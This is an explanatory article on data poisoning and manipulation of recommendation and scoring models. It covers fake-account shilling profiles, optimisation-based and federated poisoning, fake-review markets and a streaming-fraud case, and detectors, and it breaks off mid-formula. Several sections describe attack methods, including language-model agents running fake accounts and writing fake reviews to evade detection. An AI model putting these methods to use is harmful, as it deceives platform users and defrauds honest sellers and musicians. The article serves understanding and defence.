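# Protecting recommendation and scoring models from data poisoning, adversarial inputs and insider manipulation

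## What these models decide and who profits from manipulating them

A recommendation model ranks items for a user, usually by learning from the past behaviour of many users. Online shops, music services and video sites use these models to decide what people see first. A scoring model turns facts about a person, a transaction or an asset into a number used to make a decision, such as whether a bank lends or whether a card payment goes through. Both kinds of model run on data that other people supply, and both determine who gets money or attention, so some of those people have a reason to supply false data. Staff and owners who can change the model directly sometimes have a reason to do so.

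### How a recommendation model learns

The input is the rating matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. Here is a small invented one, with ratings from one to five stars.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Ana has not seen film D. Collaborative filtering means predicting what Ana will make of it from the ratings that other people gave.

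The simplest way is to find Ana's nearest neighbours, the users whose tastes are most similar to hers. A common measure of similarity is the correlation between two users' rows of ratings, which is 1 when the ratings rise and fall exactly together and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions. Over films A, B and C, Ana's correlation is 0.97 with both Ben and Cara, and −1 with Dev. So the model averages Ben's and Cara's ratings of film D and predicts 4.5 stars for Ana, which puts the film near the top of her list.

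Matrix factorisation gets there differently. It gives every user a number *p* and every film a number *q*, and predicts each rating as

3 + *p* × *q*

where 3 is the middle of the scale. Training means searching for the values of *p* and *q* that make the squared errors on the known ratings as small as possible in total. For the table above the search ends with Ana at about 1.85, Dev at −1.92 and film D at 0.94, so the prediction for Ana is 3 + 1.85 × 0.94, or 4.7 stars. Nobody tells the model what the numbers mean. (They might track a liking for comedies, or nothing with a name.) Working systems use many numbers per user and per film instead of one, and add a penalty on large values so that the model does not simply memorise the table.

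False rows affect the two methods differently. Suppose an attacker adds two fake accounts that pass as independent users, copy Ana's three ratings and give film D one star. Because they match Ana perfectly, they replace Ben and Cara as her nearest neighbours, and her predicted rating for film D falls from 4.5 stars to 1. Predictions for users who look nothing like the fake accounts barely change. Under matrix factorisation, the same two rows shift the number attached to film D, which is used to predict every user's rating of that film.

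### How a scoring model reaches a decision

A scoring model starts from features, which are measured facts about the case in hand. Take an invented lender that looks at two of them, the number of late payments and the ratio of debt to income. Its model computes

*z* = −3 + 0.8 × (late payments) + 4 × (debt ÷ income)

and converts *z* into a probability of default, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)). The weights come from past loans whose outcome the lender knows. An applicant with one late payment, $18,000 of debt and an income of $40,000 gets *z* = −0.4, which is a 40% chance of default. The lender refuses anyone above 35%, so this applicant gets no loan.

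The 35% threshold makes scoring models attractive to manipulate because a small change to a score near it can reverse the decision, while the same change elsewhere usually has no effect. If the applicant claims an income of $46,000, the score falls just under 35% and the loan is approved, but a claim of $45,000 would not have been enough.

### Three routes of attack

In data poisoning, an attacker places false data where the model will learn from it, before or during training. The two accounts that copied Ana are an example. The damage stays in the model until somebody finds the false data, removes it and retrains the model.

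An adversarial input acts later, on a model that has finished training. The attacker alters only the input, not the model, as the loan applicant did with the income figure. Each altered input produces one wrong decision. In practice, an adversarial input can also end up poisoning the model, because many services keep retraining on the inputs they receive, and this month's false application may be next month's training data.

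An insider, meaning anyone with authorised access to the model, its data or its settings, including its owner, can change its decisions without poisoning data or crafting adversarial inputs. Somebody at the lender could move the threshold from 35% to 45%, and the same applicant would pass with an accurate form. US authorities accuse a researcher at the hedge fund Two Sigma of changing trading models in roughly this way. Screening outside data cannot catch such a change, because none of that data is false.

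### Writing down the attacker

A model's security can only be judged against a specified attacker. A threat model is a written statement of that attacker's aim, access, knowledge and budget.

An attacker may aim to promote a target item, demote a rival's, degrade the model for everyone, or push one case across a threshold. The attacker's access may be limited to the sign-up page and the rating button, or it may extend to the training database. Knowledge ranges from a guess that good ratings help to a full copy of the model and its defences. Budget limits how many accounts, queries or altered inputs the attacker can use.

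A usable statement for an invented online shop might read as follows. A seller wants one kettle to appear among the first ten results for "kettle". The seller can open ordinary customer accounts, buy products and post reviews, but cannot read or alter the shop's systems. The seller knows that ratings and sales raise a product's position but doesn't know the formula. The seller will spend up to $2,000.

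Every part of that statement changes what counts as a good defence. A filter that stops twenty crude accounts may fail against two hundred careful ones, or against twenty if the seller has learnt how the filter works. Leaving out the budget is probably the easiest mistake to make, because someone who controls enough users can manipulate almost any model that learns from them.

### When an attack pays

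Most attackers of this sort want money, so their budget follows from what they expect to earn. An attack with fake accounts pays, on average, when

expected extra profit > (number of accounts × cost per account) + (chance of punishment × cost of punishment).

In an example with invented numbers, the kettle seller buys 200 accounts at $8 each, for $1,600. The campaign sells 400 extra kettles at a profit of $6 each, which makes $2,400. The seller also faces a 2% chance of a ban that would cost $20,000, an expected penalty of $400, so the attack's expected profit is $400.

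The shop can erase that thin margin without stopping every fake account. It can make accounts more expensive to create or keep, since the attack loses money if each one costs more than $10. It can double the chance of a ban to 4%, at which point the seller only breaks even. Or it can limit how far each account moves the ranking, so that the campaign sells fewer than 334 extra kettles instead of 400.

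The inequality treats the number of accounts as fixed, whereas a real seller chooses it. More accounts bring more sales but also raise the chance of detection, so a sensible attacker adds accounts until the expense and added risk of another outweigh what it would earn. Careful attackers therefore keep their operations small or spread them out.

### The market for fake reviews

Field evidence on the prices is unusually good for Amazon. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they identified about 23 such groups with about 16,000 members each, though some people belonged to several groups. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they recorded roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were soliciting fake reviews, and followed those products' ratings, search positions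 and sales ranks on Amazon. They also tracked reviews of 2,714 competing products for comparison.

In the usual deal, a reviewer finds the product by searching for keywords that the seller supplies, buys it at full price, posts a five-star review and receives a refund through PayPal. The purchase is real, so Amazon labels the review as verified. Sellers recruit only people in the United States with an Amazon account and a history of reviews. For about 15% of products the seller added a cash commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15, so most of the cost is the product itself.

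From this He and colleagues derive the number of extra genuine sales that one fake review must bring in to pay for itself. Write *m* for the seller's gross margin as a share of the price, *t* for sales tax (6.56% on average), *f* for PayPal's fee (2.9%) and *c* for Amazon's commission (8% or 15% in almost all categories). Without a cash commission to the reviewer, the seller loses the cost of making the product plus the slices that go to the tax office, PayPal and Amazon. As a share of the price that comes to 1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*. Each genuine sale earns *m* − *c*. Dividing one by the other gives

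break-even sales = (1 − *m* + *t* + *f* + *c*) ÷ (*m* − *c*)

and the price drops out. At an 8% commission this becomes (1.175 − *m*) ÷ (*m* − 0.08).

Their example compares two products that both sell for $25. For the one that costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19.40 and each extra sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales per review to break even. For the one that costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. A seller whose margin reaches about 63% of the price needs only one. If the product that is cheaper to make is also the worse one, as in their example, the worse product needs fewer extra sales to recover the cost of a fake review. This may also explain why sellers seldom attack each other with fake one-star reviews, since the attacker would have to pay the full price of the rival's product and would share the benefit with every other competitor. The calculation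 leaves out any risk of punishment, so a cautious seller would require at least this many extra sales.

In the two weeks after sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, average weekly ratings rose by about 0.11 stars relative to the comparison products, and the products moved about a third closer to the top of the search results. Estimated sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. The extra units include those bought by the paid reviewers, so the increase alone doesn't show that sellers profited. Sellers also advertised more and cut prices during this period.

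To isolate the effect of fake reviews on sales, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the purge behaved like other buyers of fake reviews but did not get the boost, so they serve as a natural control group. The comparison points to a large causal effect on sales. This is much stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures, though it covers only one platform in one period.

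Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products in the sample, and the deletions seemed well targeted. But they came after more than 100 days on average, when the sellers had already made the sales. Recruitment campaigns lasted only 23 days on average, and half ended within about six days.

More than two weeks after recruitment began, the gain in ratings had become statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the gain in search position had not shrunk. Even two months after a campaign ended, the gain in position had not substantially reversed. He and colleagues infer that Amazon was not using search rank to punish these sellers, and suggest that it could.

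The data mostly contradict the idea that fake reviews are a kind of advertising that gets good but unknown products noticed, though economic theory allows for it. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were in their first month on sale when their sellers began recruiting reviewers. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell below where they had started and the share of one-star reviews rose, most sharply among young products, which suggests that buyers found out they had been misled.

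### Fake listeners and a shared royalty pool

The same financial incentive exists in music streaming, where one large-scale scheme led to a criminal conviction. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes a scheme that ran from about 2017 to 2024. Smith, a musician from North Carolina, opened thousands of accounts on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, used software to play his own songs on them around the clock, and collected the royalties.

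The scheme made money because streaming services set aside a percentage of their revenue and divide it among rights holders in proportion to their streams. A fake stream therefore earns as much as a real one, and the money comes out of other musicians' shares. Smith was attacking a payment formula rather than a recommendation model, but he used the same tools that people use to poison recommendation models, accounts posing as independent users. He also had to get past the services' fraud detection.

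In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a business plan that used 52 cloud-computing accounts with 20 fake listeners each, or 1,040 in total. Each listener could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily streams. At half a cent per stream, Smith expected $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year. Each fake listener would bring in about $1,160 a year, or $97 a month, before costs.

The costs were small by comparison. Smith bought email addresses in bulk, paid people to fill in sign-up forms, and chose family plans because they cost the least per account. From about 2020 to 2023, he put more than $1.3 million of royalties onto debit cards in false names to pay for the subscriptions. At its peak, the operation had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

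The risk of detection limited the scheme more than subscription fees did. A song with a billion plays attracts attention, so Smith needed many songs with few plays each. "We need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", Smith wrote to two associates in 2018. No human catalogue was big enough, so Smith turned to the head of an AI music company, who supplied hundreds of thousands of generated tracks in return for the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue. In effect, Smith paid to evade a detector that looked for unusual activity song by song.

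The scheme worked for years despite repeated suspicion. One distribution company questioned a song in March 2018 and moved to withdraw Smith's releases that October. A streaming service accused Smith of fraud in March 2019, but Smith denied wrongdoing and continued. In 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, the body that distributes certain US songwriting royalties, halted its payments, and Smith's representatives insisted that a human had written the songs. Smith was arrested in September 2024.

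Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and agreed to forfeit over $8 million (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). The indictment had put the proceeds at more than $10 million. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October 2026 (US Department of Justice, 2026, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). In Denmark, a court sentenced a man to 18 months in March 2024 for inflating streams of 689 tracks, and a higher court raised the sentence to 24 months in February 2025.

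The prison term changes the incentives more than the forfeiture does. Forfeiture takes back the gain, but only from people who are caught. If forfeiture were the only penalty, a scheme like Smith's, with a gain of $8 million and a single cost of $1.3 million, would still be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeded about 84%. The AI company's share and other expenses lower that threshold, though hardly to a level that enforcement has reached. An industry group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" draws people into such fraud. With one US conviction so far, that perception is not unreasonable.

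### The US rule against fake reviews

The United States has tried to raise the expected penalty for manipulating reviews through regulation. *Fake reviews are influencing billions of dollars in purchasing decisions* cites an estimate by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that between $55 billion and $146 billion of goods and services sold in 2023 had some association with fraudulent reviews. Buyers' losses would be an unknown part of those sales.

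The FTC's Consumer Review Rule took full effect in October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, it prohibits fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, and reviews by people who hide a family or insider connection to the company. Forster adds that the rule also covers review suppression and the improper use of follower and view counts, which are close to the signals that many recommendation models learn from.

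Enforcement began with warning letters, which the FTC sent on 22 December 2025 to ten companies that it did not name publicly. The letters are not findings of liability. Some of the conduct at issue was fairly simple. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) mentions companies that paid employees to solicit five-star reviews from friends and family. On the same day, the agency cleared an AI company of responsibility for fake reviews despite an earlier settlement, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025).

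The penalty is severe on paper, at up to $53,088 per violation. If each fake review brings in five extra sales of the $25 product that costs $15 to make, the seller clears about $20.60 per review. If every fake review counted as a violation and punishment meant the maximum fine, a one in 2,600 chance of being punished would be enough to make the practice unprofitable. It is doubtful that sellers outside the agency's easy reach face even that chance. Using US trademark records, He and colleagues could trace about 70% of the products they studied to a seller, and 84% of those were in China.

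## How fake accounts change recommendations

Few sellers of fake reviews are fined, so a platform has to limit how much fake accounts can affect the model. The effect of a single account depends on how the model combines ratings and how many genuine users have rated the same item.

### One fake viewer

Return to Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, and add a film E that Ana has not seen. Ben gave it 2 stars, Cara 1 and Dev 4. This time the model ignores anyone whose tastes correlate negatively with Ana's and weights everyone else by how closely they match her:

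prediction = sum of (correlation × rating) ÷ sum of correlations

Ben and Cara both have a correlation of 0.97 with Ana, so the prediction is (0.97 × 2 + 0.97 × 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.97), or 1.5 stars. Film E stays low on Ana's list.

Now film E's distributor opens one account, copies Ana's ratings of films A, B and C, and gives film E 5 stars. The copy correlates perfectly with Ana and gets a weight of 1. The prediction becomes (0.97 × 2 + 0.97 × 1 + 1 × 5) ÷ (0.97 + 0.97 + 1), or 2.7 stars. A second copy raises it to 3.3 and a third to 3.6.

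Each extra copy moves the prediction less than the one before, and every copy has less effect when more genuine users have rated the film. If 200 genuine neighbours had given film E the same average of 1.5 stars, the first copy would have moved the prediction by only about 0.02 stars. But many systems use a fixed number of neighbours, such as the closest 20. Perfect copies rank ahead of all genuine users whose tastes match Ana's less than perfectly, so 20 copies would fill all 20 places and force a prediction of 5 stars, however many genuine users disliked the film.

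### Profiles that fit many users at once

To copy Ana, an attacker needs her ratings, which an outsider may not be able to see. A distributor also wants to reach thousands of viewers, not just Ana. Between 2002 and 2007, researchers designed fake profiles that resemble many users at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the structure these profiles share. Every profile rates the target item, along with filler items that make the account look ordinary. Some profiles also rate a few items that the attacker chooses for a specific purpose.

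| Profile | Ratings apart from the target item | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random items, with ratings scattered around the site's overall average | The overall average |
| Average | Random items, each rated close to its own average | The average rating of every item used |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for famous items, plus random items | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top marks for items that one group loves, low marks for others | What that group likes |

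The average profile works well on the toy table. Films A, B and C have average ratings of 3.75, 3.75 and 2.25, which round to 4, 4 and 2. These are the same as Cara's ratings, so a fake account that uses them has a correlation of 0.97 with Ana. The distributor needs only the averages to create this account, and many sites print them beside each item. The account doesn't influence Dev's recommendations in the same way, because Dev's tastes are opposite to Ana's.

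*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits Lam and Riedl (2004) with the random and average profiles, and Mobasher and colleagues (2005) with the other two. By 2007 Mobasher's group had added profiles for demoting a rival, including one that gives the rival the lowest rating and everything else the highest.

These templates have little effect on newer models. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to promote five films by adding 60 fake accounts to MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings with about 6,000 users. Without an attack, a matrix factorisation model put at least one of the five films among the top 20 recommendations for 6.14% of users. This share, called the hit ratio, rose to 6.20% with random profiles and 6.30% with profiles padded with popular films. Both changes are well within the variation between runs. Fake profiles computed by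 optimisation raised the hit ratio to 8.08%.

### Choosing fake data by optimisation

The attacker wants the fake data that will do most for the target item after the platform has trained on it. Write *F* for the fake data and *θ* for the model parameters. Let *L* be the training error, and let *A* be a measure that falls as the target item climbs users' lists. The attacker's problem is then to

choose *F* to minimise *A*(*θ*\*),

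where *θ*\* is the *θ* that minimises *L*(real data, *θ*) + *L*(*F*, *θ*).

The attacker's optimisation problem has two levels, with one minimisation inside the other. The platform trains its model as usual to fit its data, and the attacker has to choose the fake accounts' activity by predicting the model this training will produce.

An attacker cannot feasibly find the best set of fake data by testing every possibility. In the MovieLens experiment, each of the 60 fake accounts could rate up to 38 of 3,232 films. By Xie and colleagues' formula, the number of possible sets has about 8,000 digits, and testing each one requires training a model. Improving a set in small steps is also difficult, because an account has either watched a film or not.

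Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how the model's parameters would shift if the platform added one more piece of data. The shift is roughly −*H*⁻¹*g*, where *g* is the gradient of the training error on the new data and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the existing training error. *H* measures how sharply that existing error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

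Matrix factorisation gives a simple case. The model predicts 3 + *p* × *q*, with *p* for the user and *q* for the film. Suppose ten genuine users, all with *p* = 1, gave a film 2 stars. Training sets *q* to −1. Keep every *p* fixed and add a fake account that also has *p* = 1 and gives the film 5 stars. The estimate is

change in *q* ≈ *p* × (fake rating − predicted rating) ÷ (sum of *p*² over genuine raters)

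which is 1 × (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.3. Actual retraining would change *q* by 0.27, so the shortcut is quite accurate. For ten such accounts it is not: the estimate is 3 and the true change 1.5.

A defender can also use the formula to identify which accounts to worry about. An account has the most influence when its rating is far from the prediction, when its *p* is extreme, and when few genuine users have rated the item. With *p* = 2, the same five-star rating would have moved *q* by 0.57, about twice as far. The attacker controls *p* through the filler ratings, which explains why computed profiles work better than random ones. In 2020, Fang, Gong and Liu used influence functions to design an attack on lists of top recommendations.

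Mao et al. and Xie et al. use another approximation. They temporarily treat each yes-or-no entry in the fake data as an adjustable number, work out which adjustments would help the target item most, make them, and round the result to a plausible set of interactions. Then they retrain their own model and repeat.

### Attacking an unknown model

Attackers need a model to run that procedure on, but outsiders rarely know which one a platform uses. They train a stand-in, called a surrogate model, on whatever data they can get, and hope that fake data that works on the surrogate will also work on the platform's model.

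Fake data tuned against one recommendation model can also work on others, but less well. When Xie and colleagues tuned an existing attack on one kind of matrix factorisation, the share of users who saw a target film in their top ten rose by 32% on that model. The same fake data raised the share by 16%, 18% and 22% on three other models, because the attack had in effect overfitted to the model it was tuned on.

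To make the attack transfer better, they shift the surrogate's parameters slightly at each step, in the direction that hurts the attack most, and choose fake data that still works after the shift. On BPR, a model trained to rank pairs of items, the hit ratio for the top 20 was 2.94% without an attack. The original attack raised it to 3.33% and the improved one to 4.34%, with the same number of fake accounts. Keeping a model secret therefore protects a platform less than the earlier transfer results suggested.

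The size of the dataset made a larger difference. In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues set the number of fake accounts at 1% of the number of genuine users. They reported results as percentages, which are converted here into numbers of people. On LightGCN, a model that learns from the network of links between users and items, their strongest attack used 60 accounts on MovieLens and showed a target film to about 150 more people. On a set of Amazon book ratings with 52,643 users and 91,599 books, the same method used 526 accounts and showed a target book to about 26 more people. At the kettle seller's invented price of $8 per account, reaching those 26 people would cost more than $4,000.

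Obscure items are also harder to get onto a recommendation list because they start so far down, even though a few ratings can change their scores a lot. One of the improved attacks raised the hit ratio on the matrix factorisation model from 8.7% to 12.2% for popular films, but only from 0.26% to 0.53% for unpopular ones.

### Borrowing a popular item's audience

Attackers can promote an item by linking it to one that is already popular. The simplest version exploits "people who viewed this also viewed" lists, which depend on how many visitors two items share. Suppose the tenth item on a popular kettle's list shares 300 visitors with it, and a seller's kettle shares 20. Then 281 fake visitors to both kettles' pages would put the seller's kettle on the list, however many customers the shop has. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) works out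 how to allocate a limited number of fake visits for the greatest effect.

IndirectAD applies the idea to models that learn from the whole rating matrix. Mao and colleagues first look for a trigger item that is easy to promote to the users they want to reach. Their fake accounts then interact with both the trigger and the target item, so the model learns to treat the two as related and the target rises in the recommendations along with the trigger.

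In a test on Amazon book ratings from 21,965 users, ten fake accounts (0.1% of the users whose data the attack used) raised the hit ratio from zero to 1.14%, and five accounts (0.05%) raised it to 0.38%. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts had no effect. The newer attack still reached very few people. The percentages are all whole multiples of 1 in 1,050, which suggests a test group of about that size. If so, ten accounts reached 12 people and five accounts reached four.

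The group also consisted of people with similar tastes, which makes a suitable trigger easier to find. Against a randomly chosen third of users, the hit ratios were 0.40% with ten accounts and 0.01% with five. On MovieLens, 0.05% meant a single fake account, and for two of the three models its apparent gain was smaller than the difference between two measurements of the unattacked model. So the book results support the trigger idea, but the MovieLens results at 0.05% provide very little evidence either way.

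The same trick has a much larger effect on generative recommenders. These models give each item a short code, read the codes in a user's history and write the code of the next item, much as a language model writes the next word. Short-video platforms already use such systems on a large scale. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (*AlignPoison*, 2026) tried to promote rarely chosen items to people who had just interacted with a particular popular one.

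Fake histories that simply ended in the target item had almost no effect. On Amazon's industrial and scientific products, making them 1% of the training data raised the share of top-ten lists containing the target by 0.1 percentage points. Placing a popular item immediately before the target raised that share by 43.3 points, because the model learnt that the target follows that item. When fake histories made up only 0.5% of the training data, carefully choosing the earlier items as well produced a gain of 36.7 points, compared with 19.9 points when those items were random.

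Zhang and colleagues measured these gains only on histories that ended in the chosen popular item. If one customer in 200 has just bought that item, a gain of 36.7 points among those customers adds less than 0.2 points across the whole shop. Such a narrow effect may still suit a seller, since people who have just bought a digital caliper are more likely than most to want a metal clamp. It is also harder for the platform to detect, because overall statistics barely change.

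### Accounts run by AI agents

In all of these attacks, the attacker prepares the fake data in advance, but a group of AI agents can change course during the attack. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model coordinates others that run the fake accounts. The attack lasts up to 18 rounds. In each round, some accounts test how the recommender responds, some behave like ordinary customers, a few promote the target and some do nothing. If the target stops rising or the platform seems to be discarding the accounts' actions, the coordinator slows the attack or swaps accounts.

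Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack using agents on a small film dataset. It raised the share of users with an unpopular target item in their top ten recommendations from 0.18% to 4.0%, while the best earlier attack reached about 1.4%. On Amazon data with a neural network model, the share rose from 0.05% to 1.5%, compared with about 0.5% for the best earlier attack. Every method used the same number of fake accounts. The researchers tried numbers equal to 0.5% to 3% of users, but do not state which produced these results. They also found that existing detectors did much worse against the agents than against earlier attacks.

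The saving in effort may matter as much as the extra exposure. The agents took about 24 minutes, while some older methods needed hours of training for each new campaign. An attacker also no longer needs to know how to set up a two-level optimisation. Replacing a leading commercial language model with one small enough to run on a laptop roughly halved the effect.

Language models can also write the reviews. This matters most for recommenders that learn about users and items from review text, because a fake review directly changes how the recommender represents the target item. Yang and colleagues gave a language model the target item's picture and description, along with genuine reviews of similar products, and asked it for reviews to match the fake ratings. Against a recommender that uses review text, fake accounts amounting to 0.5% of users raised the top-ten hit ratio for a musical product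 from zero to 33%. An earlier method that used GPT-2, a much weaker language model, reached 12%.

Those numbers come from a dataset of 1,429 users and 900 products. At that size, 0.5% of users is about seven accounts, and a list of ten products covers more than 1% of the catalogue. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the same share of fake accounts produced a hit ratio of 8%. Yang and colleagues also report high hit ratios for recommenders that use only ratings, but they don't give the hit ratios from before the attack, so it is unclear how much of the exposure the fake accounts caused.

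### When training happens on users' devices

Some recommenders use federated training, in which the server never collects users' ratings. Each user's phone keeps the user's history, trains a copy of the model on it and sends back only the proposed changes to the shared parameters. The server combines the changes from many phones and sends out a new version of the model.

Training a recommendation model on users' phones protects privacy but also helps attackers. A fake account on an ordinary site can only rate, click or buy, whereas an attacker who controls a phone can send the server any numbers as a model update. The attacker also receives the shared part of the current model in every round, so there is less need to guess at it from outside. The server cannot check a suspicious update against the ratings behind it because it never sees them.

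*Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses this access to promote an item to only one group of users. Earlier federated attacks tended to promote the item to everyone, which makes them easier to notice. To find older users, an attacker might pick medications and walking canes as typical purchases. The malicious phones construct imitation users who bought those things, then send updates that pull the target item towards them and push it away from imitation users who bought other things. Yan and colleagues report strong results on three datasets even when only 0.1% of users are malicious.

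### How realistic the experiments are

Doubts about this research usually start with the number of fake accounts an attack needs. Earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of users, or 10,000 on a platform with a million users. Mao and colleagues argue that 0.05% can be enough, which would be 500 accounts on the same platform. However, their experiments at that ratio used between one and seven accounts, and they don't show that the percentage holds on a platform a hundred times larger.

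Both sides of that argument probably use the wrong denominator. In the hand calculations, the effect of fake accounts depended on how many genuine users had rated the target item, or how many visitors separated it from tenth place on a list, not on the total number of users. A new product on a huge platform may need only a few dozen fake ratings to change its score, but it then has to compete with a far larger catalogue for a place on anyone's list. The 526 accounts in the Amazon book experiment faced the same competition.

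The experiments are also generous about access.

| Study | Smallest share of fake data tested | What the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 0.05% | Records of half the genuine users |
| Xie and colleagues | 1% | Records of all the genuine users |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5% | Genuine records, plus the recommendations shown to the fake accounts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.5% | The full catalogue, plus recommendations for any history the attacker invents |
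| Yang and colleagues | 0.5% | Some of the genuine records, plus public product details |
| Yan and colleagues | 0.1% | The shared model parameters in every training round |

Attackers can easily get some of the information they need. Amazon and the game shop Steam have published large sets of user data, and anyone can read product pages. It is harder to find out what a recommender would show after any invented history, because an ordinary account has only its own history. Zhang and colleagues found that about 100 such queries worked nearly as well as unlimited queries on one dataset, so limiting how often outsiders can query the recommender this way may not help much if they can do it at all.

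The usual test also leaves out retraining. It trains a new model on a fixed dataset that includes the fake accounts, then measures the recommendation lists once. Real platforms keep updating, so genuine behaviour may gradually outweigh the fake data, or customers may click on the promoted item and reinforce it. An experiment on stored data can't capture either effect. It also makes the agents look faster than they would be on a real platform. If a shop updated its recommendations once a day, 18 rounds of feedback would take more than two weeks.

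The fake accounts in these experiments never have to get past a sign-up check, a payment system or a fraud team. Partly for this reason, Mao and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence about industrial platforms. Xie and colleagues tested three research defences, which reduced one attack's top-ten hit ratio on BPR from 1.81% to between 1.46% and 1.62%. However, those defences work on the training data, not on the accounts.

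Tests on live sites avoid most of these objections, since the platform's own model and filters decide the outcome. Mao and colleagues cite two such studies. In 2013, Xing and colleagues attacked YouTube, Google and Amazon by making people's browsers send fake clicks in those people's names, so the attacks needed no fake accounts. In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai attacked YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp, and required only the recommendation lists that the sites showed to everyone. Both studies confirm that outsiders could influence commercial recommenders, but they are poor evidence of how well the same sites would resist attacks today, after years of changes to models and filters.

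Later evidence comes from the Amazon sellers whom He and colleagues tracked in 2019 and 2020, though it concerns search results and there was no controlled attack. The sellers' reviewers were real customers making real purchases, so the sellers got past most of the obstacles that the laboratory studies leave out.

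## Screening data and training on what may be poisoned

The Amazon sellers recruited real customers. Attackers who cannot do this have to open fake accounts themselves, and a platform can make that expensive. It can then look for the fake accounts that get in, and train its model so that the ones it misses have less effect on it.

### Making accounts expensive and ratings traceable

Poisoning a model can be "as easy as creating a new user account", according to Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. A shop can make it harder by counting only ratings from customers who bought the product. In the kettle example, each $8 account brought in sales worth $12. Under the new rule, each account also has to buy a kettle. If each purchase costs anything near $19.40, the cost of a fake review in He and colleagues' example, the campaign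 loses money. Sellers whose fake reviews bring in more sales will still pay for them, as many did on Amazon.

A minimum account age helps less, because an attacker can open accounts in advance or recruit people who already have them. A delay before a rating counts is harder to get around. With a 30-day delay, at least half of the recruitment campaigns on Amazon would have ended before their first rating moved the ranking. The delay would also slow the feedback to attackers. At one round a month, an 18-round attack by the AI agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested would take a year and a half. But the delay would also hold back ratings of honest new products, and a news site can't ignore clicks for a month. Such a site could instead give new accounts a low weight that rises with time.

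The platform should also record the account, time, purchase, device and payment card behind each rating, and every training run that used the rating. Staff can use these records to connect accounts that share a card, and later to remove one campaign's ratings and retrain without throwing out everything else from the same month. The records don't prove that a rating is false.

### How a detector works

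Simple detectors check one account at a time, for instance by measuring how far its ratings are from each item's average. Others look for groups of accounts that rate the same items. Some recent detectors ask a language model whether an account's history makes sense as one person's taste.

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in two stages. The first uses only the rating matrix. It compresses each user's row into a few numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which users differ most. It then flags users whose compressed row is almost the same as another user's or whose history consists largely of unpopular items, and treats the rest as genuine.

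In the second stage, a language model reads the titles and descriptions of everything a flagged user has interacted with. Li and colleagues first had Llama-3-70B score each user from 1 to 5, and treated users who scored below 3 as fake. They then used reinforcement learning on labelled histories to train SemanticShield, a model about one-fiftieth the size. The training rewarded correct verdicts and penalized wrong ones, with a larger penalty for calling a fake account genuine than for calling a genuine account fake.

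The detectors were tested against six attacks on each of three datasets. Each cell shows the average share of fake accounts caught, then the share of genuine users wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older PCA method | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

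On the film data, the older method caught none of the fakes from the four newer attacks and flagged 17% of genuine users. SemanticShield was trained on examples of all six attacks, so its results on two attacks that were not in its training data are more informative. It caught 96.7% to 100% of those fakes.

These are strong results from small tests. SemanticShield's detection rates are all whole multiples of 1 in 60, which suggests about 60 fake accounts per test. Catching 60 out of 60 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 5%. A bigger worry is that none of the attackers was trying to evade this detector. An attacker who knew the first stage's thresholds could make the fake accounts different from each other and add enough popular items that the accounts would never reach the language model.

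### When half the flags are wrong

Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, 1% of them fake, and a detector that catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of genuine users. The detector flags 95,000 of the 100,000 fake accounts and 99,000 of the 9.9 million genuine ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong.

In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that are fake, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

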